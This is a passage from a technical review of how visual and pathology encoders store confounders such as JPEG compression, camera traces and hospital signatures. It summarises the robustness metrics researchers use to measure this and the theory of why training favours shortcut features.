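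The training set contained no defects for the grain to correlate with, so D2Neighbors's fault comes from its distance formula. But the grain is noise and the detector has no learned encoder, so we can learn little from this case about how encoders come to store confounders.

### Repairs without retraining the encoder

The repair for the detectors was to blur every image before training and use. With the new resizing method, D2Neighbors then scored 0.93 and PatchCore scored 0.96.

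Kauffmann and colleagues searched an early layer of CLIP for the feature maps (each the output of one filter across the whole image) that responded most to text, and removed them. They then trained a new truck classifier on the modified model.

| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with added logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
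| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps eliminated nearly all the damage without reducing ordinary accuracy, while removing 20 also destroyed useful features. The repair changes the encoder itself, so all later users would benefit, but someone has to notice the text first. It would also harm any task that involves reading.

### Traces of cameras and file compression

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied traces that, unlike text and people, are mostly invisible to viewers, such as the strength of JPEG compression or the type of camera. They tested 47 released encoders of three kinds: those trained with captions, like CLIP; those trained with ImageNet labels; and self-supervised encoders, like DINO, which learn from images alone.

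Linear probes on most of these latents could identify how an image had been processed. With the best caption-trained encoders, the probes were over 80% accurate at identifying which of six JPEG settings, three degrees of sharpening or three sizes the researchers had used on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders.

Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera records. They covered the central 95% of each picture so that a probe could not guess the camera from the subject. Using only the remaining border, probes on every caption-trained encoder identified the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. Accuracy did not exceed 30% for any self-supervised encoder.

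They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its match by similarity. Encoders that almost always succeeded when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera could succeed less than 85% of the time when the wrong candidates came from the same type as the query.

Ramos and colleagues suspected that augmentations explained the difference between kinds of encoder. Self-supervised training usually distorts colours and blurs images heavily, whereas CLIP's training does not. They trained CLIP-style encoders on the same 15 million images with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The augmentations made the processing traces much harder to detect, though the effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. The SigLIP family of encoders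 didn't fit the pattern, because it encodes relatively little about JPEG compression although its training uses no heavy augmentation. The researchers concluded that they could not identify the cause.

### Varying the correlation between compression and class

A year later, largely the same team proposed that the cause lies in the data. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of building plots. If camera settings or compression differ between subjects, an encoder that learns to predict labels or captions can use the traces they leave as evidence of the subject.

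Stojnić and colleagues use two measures. Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear probe trained to identify the camera or processing setting from the latent. Distraction measures how much these settings interfere with recognising the subject. For each test image, they apply its JPEG setting to the training images of the same class and a different setting to all the others. They classify the test image by its nearest neighbours, then swap the two settings and classify it again. Distraction is the difference between the two accuracies, and it is zero if compression does not affect which images are neighbours.

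In the main experiment, they defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0%, compression gives no information about the class, and at p = 100%, it narrows the choice to about 45 classes. They trained a new supervised ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

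At p = 0, probes identified the JPEG setting little better than chance. Metadata prediction and distraction both rose with p. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images once the correlation was strong, but rose on test images with the same artificial link between compression and class. Zech and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the link between hospital and pneumonia.

The encoders trained with a strong correlation between compression and class also captured more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although Stojnić and colleagues had not linked these to the classes. They infer that the network had learned to use fine pixel-level traces in general. They found similar results with two transformer networks, and when they linked image size to class instead of compression.

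The experiment is strong evidence that such correlations can cause the problem, because the network, objective and photographs stayed the same. The natural correlations are far weaker, so how much they matter is less certain. The link between JPEG setting and class, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.047 in ordinary ImageNet and 0.067 in its larger version with about 21,000 classes. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to metadata, but that version also has many more images and classes, which could explain the difference.

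### Three subsets of LAION

Captions have no fixed classes, so Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of about 40 million LAION web images with camera records into 6,238 topics. They then drew three sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample. The second included only images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera make, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The third evened out the topics within each combination. The correlation between topic and camera settings was 0.255 in the random sample, 0.396 in the set limited to common topics and 0.166 in the evened-out set.

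Camera type consistently interfered more with encoders trained with CLIP's objective on the concentrated set, and tended to interfere less with those trained on the evened-out set. The evened-out set also gave the best accuracy at recognising subjects. Probe accuracy showed no clear pattern. The three sets contained different images, so the correlation was not the only difference between them, although their common topics were broadly the same.

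### Where in the network the trace survives

Stojnić and colleagues also attached probes to each of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. After two blocks, the probes in every network already identified compression well, and they improved after the third. Accuracy then fell in the deeper blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with a strong correlation.

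Early layers therefore detect compression whether or not it is useful, and its correlation with the classes determines whether later layers discard it. Resizing followed the same pattern, even though it was not artificially linked to the classes.

### A linear repair layer

Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer after a finished encoder to repair it. They trained this layer in alternation with a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The layer's loss keeps each new latent close to the original, pushes apart the latents of images with the same JPEG setting, and drives the classifier towards equal probabilities for all settings. Training requires only images that the researchers have recompressed themselves, so it needs no camera records.

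The table compares this layer with augmentations during training (colour changes, greyscale and blur) for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Distraction is in percentage points.

| Repair | JPEG setting identified | Camera make identified | Class accuracy | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
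| Linear layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Chance | 16.7% | 11.1% | | | |

The layer reduced camera traces even though it was trained only on JPEG settings. It may therefore also reduce traces that nobody has recorded, at least if they resemble compression at the pixel level. Each repair lowered class accuracy by about one percentage point here, but the layer did not lower it on several released encoders.

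The linear probes may have missed traces that remained after the repair, since Tao and colleagues found that a nonlinear classifier could still detect a trace in brain scans when a linear probe mostly could not. The layer improved many encoders' accuracy on distorted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, but it sometimes reduced the accuracy of less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2.

### How far the two explanations conflict

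Researchers disagree least about where shortcuts come from in encoders trained with captions. CLIP's objective rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption, so those features depend on the correlations between images and captions. For example, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) found writing in about 55% of the two billion images in a LAION collection. Many of the captions repeat the writing word for word.

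Lin and colleagues then trained encoders with CLIP's objective on different sets of three million images and had them classify ImageNet photographs by comparing each with the class names. Accuracy was 20.4% after training on a random set and 19.3% when every training image contained writing but no caption repeated it. When every word of the captions also appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.2%, so the harm came from the match between writing and caption. The objective was the same throughout, so CLIP's response to text, which Kauffmann and colleagues attribute mainly to the training method, also depends heavily on the data.

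The training data also depend on earlier encoders. LAION includes only images and captions that CLIP scored as similar, and Lin and colleagues found that erasing the writing in images lowered those scores. The filter therefore favoured captions that repeat the writing in their images, and later encoders were trained on the filtered data.

Stojnić and colleagues say that self-supervised encoders such as DINO are less sensitive to metadata because their training has no labels or captions to predict, but still somewhat sensitive because metadata help to match two views of the same image. Both of their training experiments used labels or captions, so they did not test either claim by training self-supervised encoders on data with different correlations. DINO's heavy augmentations alone could explain its low sensitivity.

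Augmentations also explain why self-supervised encoders did worst in the fish test but best in the tests of camera and compression traces. Cropping often leaves a person in both views of an image, so the encoder can use the person to match the views. Blurring and colour changes damage compression traces, so the traces are less useful for matching.

One result is hard to explain by correlations in the training data. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The network was still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had reproduced the correlations in its own training data. Alternatively, some of the sensitivity may arise without any such correlation.

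An experiment could separate the explanations by combining the two designs. Researchers could train the same network on each recompressed version of ImageNet, once with labels and once with SimCLR, both with and without augmentations that damage compression traces. The data explanation predicts that sensitivity rises with the correlation under both objectives. The feature-suppression theory predicts that SimCLR will store compression even at p = 0, because knowing which of 22 settings an image has provides up to 4.5 bits towards telling it apart from other images. A stronger correlation between setting and class might make the trace less useful to SimCLR, because part of that information would duplicate what the encoder can learn from the subject.

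The experiment should also include an autoencoder, since none of the 47 encoders that Ramos and colleagues tested was trained to reconstruct pixels. Mild compression changes pixel values very little, so under the linear theory, an autoencoder with a short latent would discard the traces of compression even if they were perfectly correlated with the class.

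## How strongly pathology encoders record the hospital

Cameras and compression leave faint traces in everyday photographs. Pathology images carry much stronger traces, because laboratories treat the tissue before scanning it. Technicians freeze the sample or fix it in formalin, cut it into thin slices, stain the slices with haematoxylin (purple) and eosin (pink), and scan the glass slides. A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process whole, so software cuts it into small patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a latent.

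Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, examined how these steps leave a hospital signature on slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with over 20,000 slides from many hospitals. The colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long technicians apply it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and image files differ in compression. Networks trained to recognise the hospital from the slides reached average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the signature probably comes from the laboratory rather than the patients.

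The hospital becomes a confounder because hospitals also contribute different patients. Among the breast cancer slides, age, ancestry, receptor status and three-year outcome varied significantly between hospitals. Howard and colleagues tested how much this mattered by splitting the data in two ways. In the first split, patients from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. In the second, each hospital's patients were kept in the same set. Of 56 characteristics that networks could predict under the first split, 51 had a lower AUC under the second, and 20 were no longer detectable. For genomic ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to guessing. Characteristics clearly tied to how the tissue looks, such as tumour grade, were hardly affected.

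Training an encoder on pathology slides can strengthen the hospital signature in its features. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks of the same design on TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with over 86% for features from a network trained to classify the cancers in TCGA.

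### Probing for the hospital

Most current pathology encoders learn without labels, often with DINOv2, a successor of DINO, and the largest have trained on millions of slides. Such variety might have taught them to ignore laboratory differences. The simplest check is a probe that predicts the hospital from the latent. Its balanced accuracy gives each of the H hospitals equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (1/H) Σₕ (share of hospital h's patches that the probe assigns to h)

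*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) probed nine encoders. Linear probes identified the hospital almost perfectly on lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, and with over 90% accuracy for most encoders on lung cancer slides from five sources. After standard software was used to match the colours of all the patches, accuracy for most encoders was still over 97% on the first dataset and over 80% on the second, so the hospital signature includes more than colour.

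An invented example shows what a probe can miss. Take a tumour patch from hospital A whose nearest neighbours, by distance between latents, are these:

| Neighbour | Distance | Tissue | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Tumour | A |
| 2 | 0.12 | Tumour | A |
| 3 | 0.20 | Normal | A |
| 4 | 0.30 | Tumour | B |
| 5 | 0.40 | Normal | A |
| 6 | 0.50 | Tumour | B |

A nearest-neighbour probe assigns a patch the majority label among its closest patches. If four of a patch's five nearest neighbours come from hospital A and three contain tumour, the probes predict hospital A and tumour. Both predictions are correct, so they don't show which signal has more influence on the distances.

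A strong hospital signal does not determine how a downstream model will behave. Kömen and colleagues trained linear tumour classifiers on 30,000 patches from the two Dutch hospitals and varied how strongly tumour status correlated with hospital. In the most extreme training set, one hospital supplied all the tumour patches and the other all the normal ones. The test set always reversed this arrangement. Accuracy was above 90% when each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches for training, but fell below 50%, worse than guessing, with the most extreme training set. With intermediate mixtures, newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow did slightly better than older ones, although probes generally found stronger hospital signatures in the newer encoders.

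### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure that sets the two signals against each other. For every patch, they look at the k nearest neighbours and count how many share its tissue class and how many share its hospital. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the totals:

Rₖ = (neighbours with the same tissue class) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

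A value above 1 means that tissue influences which patches are close together more than the hospital does. Of the invented patch's five nearest neighbours, three are tumour and four are from hospital A, so its ratio is 0.75.

De Jong and colleagues used k = 50 and tested ten encoders on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancers and five hospitals. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.20. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Linear probes identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%. The cancer accuracies may slightly understate how well the encoders capture cancer type, because some patches may not contain enough information to identify it.

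For the two cancers with slides from all five hospitals, de Jong and colleagues examined the misclassified patches and their neighbours from the wrong cancer. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

The ratio's weakness is that neighbours that match a patch in both tissue and hospital count in both totals and pull the ratio towards 1. If only the invented patch's two nearest neighbours counted, the ratio would be exactly 1, although neither neighbour helps to separate the two signals. The formula also does not exclude patches from the same slide, which always match in both tissue and hospital.

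### PathoROB

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 tissue classes from 34 hospitals. Its version of the Robustness Index uses only two kinds of neighbour: matches, which have the same tissue but come from another hospital, and distractors, which have different tissue but come from the same hospital.

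RI = matches / (matches + distractors)

Both counts are totals over all patches, and the index runs from 0 to 1. The invented patch has one match (neighbour 4) and two distractors (3 and 5) among its nearest five, which gives 1/3.

All 20 encoders in the study had robustness deficits, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). BIFOLD, where several of the PathoROB researchers work, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

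In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) set out to measure what the new index misses. The index counts neighbours but doesn't account for how close they are. If neighbour 4 were at distance 0.05 instead of 0.30, the invented patch would still score 1/3.

It also leaves out any patch with no match or distractor among its k nearest neighbours, as would happen to the invented patch at k = 2. Many patches are left out this way on Camelyon, the part of PathoROB with 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue from the same two Dutch hospitals. PathoROB chooses k by how well the neighbours predict tissue, which gave k = 11 here, but the first match or distractor typically ranked about 149th. Only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the encoder, so each encoder's score is based on a different set of patches.

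### CRoMa

Grisi and colleagues replaced the count with a comparison of distances, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each patch i, they find the m nearest matches and the m nearest distractors, however far away these are, and average the distances to each group:

CRoMa(i) = (d_distractor − d_match) / (d_distractor + d_match)

The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the patch is closer to the same tissue from another hospital than to different tissue from its own hospital. For the invented patch with m = 2, the matches have an average distance of 0.40 and the distractors 0.30, so the margin is −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Moving neighbour 4 to 0.05 changes the margin to +0.04.

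Grisi and colleagues set m = 5 and excluded patches from the same slide. Because every patch has its own margin, they could report the median margin, the share of patches with margins at or below zero, and the average margin of the worst tenth.

CRoMa still depends on labels, so it cannot reveal a confounder that nobody recorded or separate the staining, scanning and patient differences that a hospital label combines. The numbers of classes and hospitals also affect its results. With six cancer grades and two hospitals, a patch has five times as many potential distractors as matches, which makes a close distractor more likely. Grisi and colleagues avoided this in one test by comparing two grades at a time.

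### Two signals in every encoder

The table shows ten of the 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested on Camelyon, followed by DINOv2-B, a comparison encoder trained on ordinary photographs. The two accuracy columns come from nearest-neighbour probes.

| Encoder | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | RI | Median CRoMa | Margin ≤ 0 | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
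| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.19 | 17.4% | −0.14 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.478 | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.664 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.375 | 0.01 | 47.0% | −0.19 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
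| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |

Across all 20 encoders, the probes' balanced accuracy was 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour and 0.91 to 1.00 for hospital. Every encoder therefore contains both signals, and they differ mainly in which one dominates the distances between patches. CONCHv1.5 and Hibou-L predict tumours equally well, but their median margins are 0.19 and −0.44. At a margin of −0.44, the matches are about 2.6 times as far away as the distractors. For a typical patch, the nearest match ranked 111th among all neighbours with Virchow2 and 9,089th with Hibou-L. Hibou-L can still predict tumours because the votes come from the closest few patches, most of which share both the tissue and the hospital.

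The numerical example shows the same thing in two dimensions. S and C are each 1 or −1, and the two latents are (S, 3C) and (3S, C). A linear probe can read both variables perfectly from either latent. But with the cosine distance that CRoMa uses, every item has a margin of −0.8 in the first latent and +0.8 in the second.

The hospital probe is nevertheless more informative here than its narrow range suggests. Ranking the encoders by probe accuracy gives almost exactly the reverse of their order by median margin (rank correlation −0.94). The probe uses nearest neighbours, so it makes mistakes only when patches from the other hospital are close. An accuracy of 0.957 means about 43 times as many mistakes as 0.999. Linear probes can detect the hospital even when it has little effect on distances, so their scores may not rank encoders the same way.

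The margins are most useful for showing how much patches differ. Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median margin, but for every encoder, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but CONCH had nearly twice the share of patches with margins at or below zero.

The encoders did better on two other parts of PathoROB. Median margins ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 for four cancers in TCGA, and from 0.11 to 0.58 for oesophageal tissue. The worst tenth of margins was still negative for every encoder, and the encoders ranked in a similar order on all three datasets. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two. It had trained only on TCGA slides, and further tests suggested that this overlap accounted for only part of its lead.

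Some encoders combine a slide's patches into a single latent. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Only PRISM had a positive median margin, at 0.26, and Prov-GigaPath's slide encoder had the lowest, at −0.41.

### Training data and training method

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that earlier studies found encoders record the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology, despite large and diverse training sets. That is now too sweeping, given the 13 positive medians on Camelyon. It is still uncertain how much more data helps. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness in PathoROB. Ranking the 20 encoders by the slide counts that Grisi and colleagues list gives a correlation of only about 0.2 with the median margins on Camelyon. Some of those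 counts are only lower bounds, and a few encoders learned partly from other encoders, which makes their data hard to count.

Comparisons within families also conflict. Virchow2 was trained on twice as many slides as Virchow. It scored higher on de Jong and colleagues' index and had higher median margins on Camelyon and TCGA, but its median margin on the oesophagus tissue was slightly lower (0.35 against 0.37). In Ebbert and Della Corte's test on prostate slides, it was also less accurate on slides the classifier had not seen (47.2% against 50.8%). Phikon-v2 was trained on far more patches than Phikon but scored lower on de Jong and colleagues' index. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and had the lowest margin on Camelyon, while CONCH was trained on about 21,000 and had one of the highest. An encoder may learn less about laboratory differences from a million slides from a few similar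 laboratories than from a smaller, more varied set.

Training with captions seems to help, though it is not enough on its own. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which learned from images paired with text, were among the top five encoders on all three datasets. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared encoders on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. It mapped the slides' latents in two dimensions and scored how separately the hospitals clustered, from about 0 for full overlap to 1 for complete separation. KEEP, a caption-trained encoder, had the lowest score, 0.028, but PLIP, which learned from pathology images and text on Twitter, had the highest, 0.686.

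In everyday photographs, caption-trained encoders carried the strongest camera and compression traces. Pathology shows the opposite pattern, possibly because of the captions. CONCH's captions come from research articles and teaching material, which presumably describe the tissue and rarely mention the laboratory. An encoder trained on images alone can use the stain to match two views of a patch, unless the augmentations alter the stain enough. No experiment here isolates the effect of captions, because the encoders also differ in size and training data.

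The same problem applies to GenBio-PathFM, which adds JEPA training to a DINO-type method. On each of the three datasets, no other encoder matched or beat it on both the median and the worst tenth. It was the only encoder with this result. Grisi and colleagues do not credit JEPA for this, because the model is also large and has its own mix of training data. Further training can also improve finished encoders. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every encoder it covers gained between 0.048 and 0.366 in mean Robustness Index.

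### Differences between slides from one hospital

An encoder that records little about the hospital may still record which slide a patch came from. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from the same Dutch hospital. Probes identified the slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, and accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed all colour. Part of the difference between slides is real biology, since each came from a different patient, but a classifier that relies on it will not work for the next patient.

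The task was to tell benign tissue from the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal prostate cancer glands look. A nearest-neighbour classifier was correct for 72% to 80% of patches when it had training patches from the same slide. On unseen slides, accuracy fell to between 47% and 60%, and six of the seven encoders scored no more than 52%. A classifier that always answered "pattern 4" would have averaged about 46%, based on the number of patches of each type.

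Virchow2, the most robust encoder in de Jong and colleagues' study, had the smallest share of neighbours from the same slide but tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides and also recorded the slide most strongly. But it received larger patches than the others, so its higher accuracy may not come from its training. The ranking is uncertain because there were only nine slides, but an encoder that recorded the slide weakly did not necessarily predict well on new ones.

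### From distances to downstream errors

A linear model can give a large weight to a direction along which embeddings vary little, so the relative distances between embeddings do not necessarily determine which features it uses. Training still tends to favour the feature that is easier to use. Grisi and colleagues repeated a PathoROB test to find out whether the margin predicts which feature that is. They trained linear probes to recognise tissue while raising the correlation between tissue and hospital, measured by Cramér's V, from 0 to 1. They kept the number of training patches and the overall shares of each tissue and hospital fixed, and used balanced test sets.

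They measured each probe's loss relative to the accuracy it had above chance at the start:

g(V) = (a(V) − a(0)) / (a(0) − chance)

Here a(V) is the balanced accuracy at correlation V, and the summary score is the average of g over V from 0 to 1. Dividing by the accuracy above chance matters when encoders start from different levels. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 both reduce plain accuracy by one-sixth, but the first removes all of the accuracy above chance and the second removes about 35% of it.

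Encoders with higher median margins lost less. The rank correlation between margin and summary score was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other two datasets. On hospitals absent from the training data, the correlation was 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77. These tests also include the ordinary difficulty of moving to a new hospital, which would weaken the correlation. The older index predicted losses about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 at the training hospitals. CRoMa's advantage is therefore that it can identify vulnerable patches, but Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that those patches are the ones a downstream model gets wrong.

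Individual encoders also follow the relation less closely than the correlations suggest. Among the slide encoders, MOOZY had a median margin of −0.02 and PRISM had 0.26, but MOOZY lost slightly less at the training hospitals (6.5% against 7.8%). MOOZY's training data included slides from the collection the test was drawn from, which may have helped it.

The downstream training data can make up for a poor margin. TITAN, another slide encoder, had a median margin of −0.30 on the prostate biopsies. Yet in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, which tested encoders on soft tissue tumours, it was among those most robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner. The encoders did particularly well when the downstream training set included a few slides with varied staining.

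## How a stored confounder causes errors in a downstream model

When a downstream model fails in a new setting, the wanted signal may be missing from the latent. Alternatively, the latent may contain the signal while the model gives too much weight to the confounder. The numerical example shows both failures exactly. We fit the downstream model by least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest average squared error, on data where Y = S + 0.8C. We then use it where Y = S, and score it by

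R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of Y)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score.

An encoder with a one-number latent keeps 3C, which has the higher variance. Least squares gives it a weight of 0.8/3, so the model predicts 0.8C. In training, the error is S, and its mean square of 1 is below Y's variance of 1.64. In use, the error is S − 0.8C, and its mean square of 1.64 is above Y's variance of 1. With a two-number latent, the mean squared error is zero in training and 0.64 in use, as calculated earlier.

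| Latent | R² in training | R² in use | R² in use after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3C | 0.39 | −0.64 | 0 |
| S and 3C | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |

Retraining here means keeping the encoder fixed and fitting new weights on examples with g = 0. If the latent contains both variables, the new weight on C is zero and the predictions become perfect. If the latent contains only 3C, the model can do no better than ignore it and predict the mean. Retraining on data in which the confounder does not predict the outcome can therefore repair the model, and it also tests whether the latent contains the signal. The test can miss a signal stored in a form that a linear model cannot use.

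Mixing a few such examples into the original training data helps much less. If a tenth of the examples have g = 0, least squares reduces C's influence by only a tenth, and the two-number model's error in use falls only from 0.64 to 0.52.

In this example, the downstream model gives weight to C because S alone cannot fully predict Y in training. Neural networks often rely on a confounder even when the signal alone would be enough.

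### Why training favours the easier feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which an easy feature and several harder ones each predicted the class. They measured a feature's difficulty by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One threshold separates the classes on the easiest feature, while on a harder one they alternate in five or seven bands along a line.

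They then shuffled one kind of feature at a time in the test data. Shuffling the easy feature reduced the networks' AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling all the harder features left it at 1.0, so the networks had ignored them. The result was the same for three types of network, and adding more of the harder features did not change it. Researchers call this preference for easy features simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined it rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

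One explanation is gradient starvation. Most classifiers minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. An example influences the next update in proportion to the slope of this loss, 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 before the model has learned anything and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the confounder alone gives an example a margin of 5, that example contributes about 1/75 as much as it did at the start to learning anything else, including the signal.

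The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a class whose examples all share one feature while only some have a second. The frequent feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. Shifting the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, was enough to make the network ignore vertical position. Longer training, several forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

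Examples that contradict the confounder reduce the model's reliance on it. At a margin of −5 the slope is 0.993, so one confident mistake has as much influence as 148 examples classified correctly at a margin of 5. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features across many datasets, and they attribute the benefit to confident mistakes of this kind.

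Squared error does not starve the signal in this way, but the model still learns the stronger feature faster. Suppose we fit the downstream model to the two-number latent by gradient descent, taking many small steps from zero weights. As in a linear autoencoder, the speed of learning is proportional to variance, so the model learns C nine times as fast as S. When it has learned 90% of C's effect, it has learned only 23% of S's. Stopping there would give an R² of 0.63 in training and −0.12 in use, although the latent contains everything needed for a perfect prediction.

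### A proof for the XOR problem

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that an easy feature can keep a network from learning a harder one. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, called the minority group. The other numbers are random.

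The network has two layers with ReLU units. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the weights through training:

- In a very short opening phase, the two layers come to agree on the direction of the shortcut.
- The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights on the signal can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. The network soon predicts the label from x₃ alone.
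- For the rest of training, the majority examples have large margins and contribute little. The shortcut's growth slows, and the signal's growth is suppressed exponentially.

The theorem shows that after about as many training steps as a network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, the accuracy of the network with the shortcut tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows.

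The main restriction is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority makes up a vanishing share of the data. The proof also requires small initial weights and large batches, and it does not cover longer training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion for a two-layer convolutional network, whose weights on the signal hardly moved from their starting values.

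With a fixed minority share, the outcome can be much better. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the weights on the shortcut grew too large, then shrank, and some units went on to learn XOR. The shortcut remained in other units. LaBonte and Muthukumar also solved simplified equations for a single unit, in which the signal grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.09 when 1% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.40 when 10% do, so the signal emerges more than four times as fast at 10%. A nearly perfect shortcut can therefore keep the signal out of the network's features, while a less reliable one may only delay it.

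### Retraining the last layer

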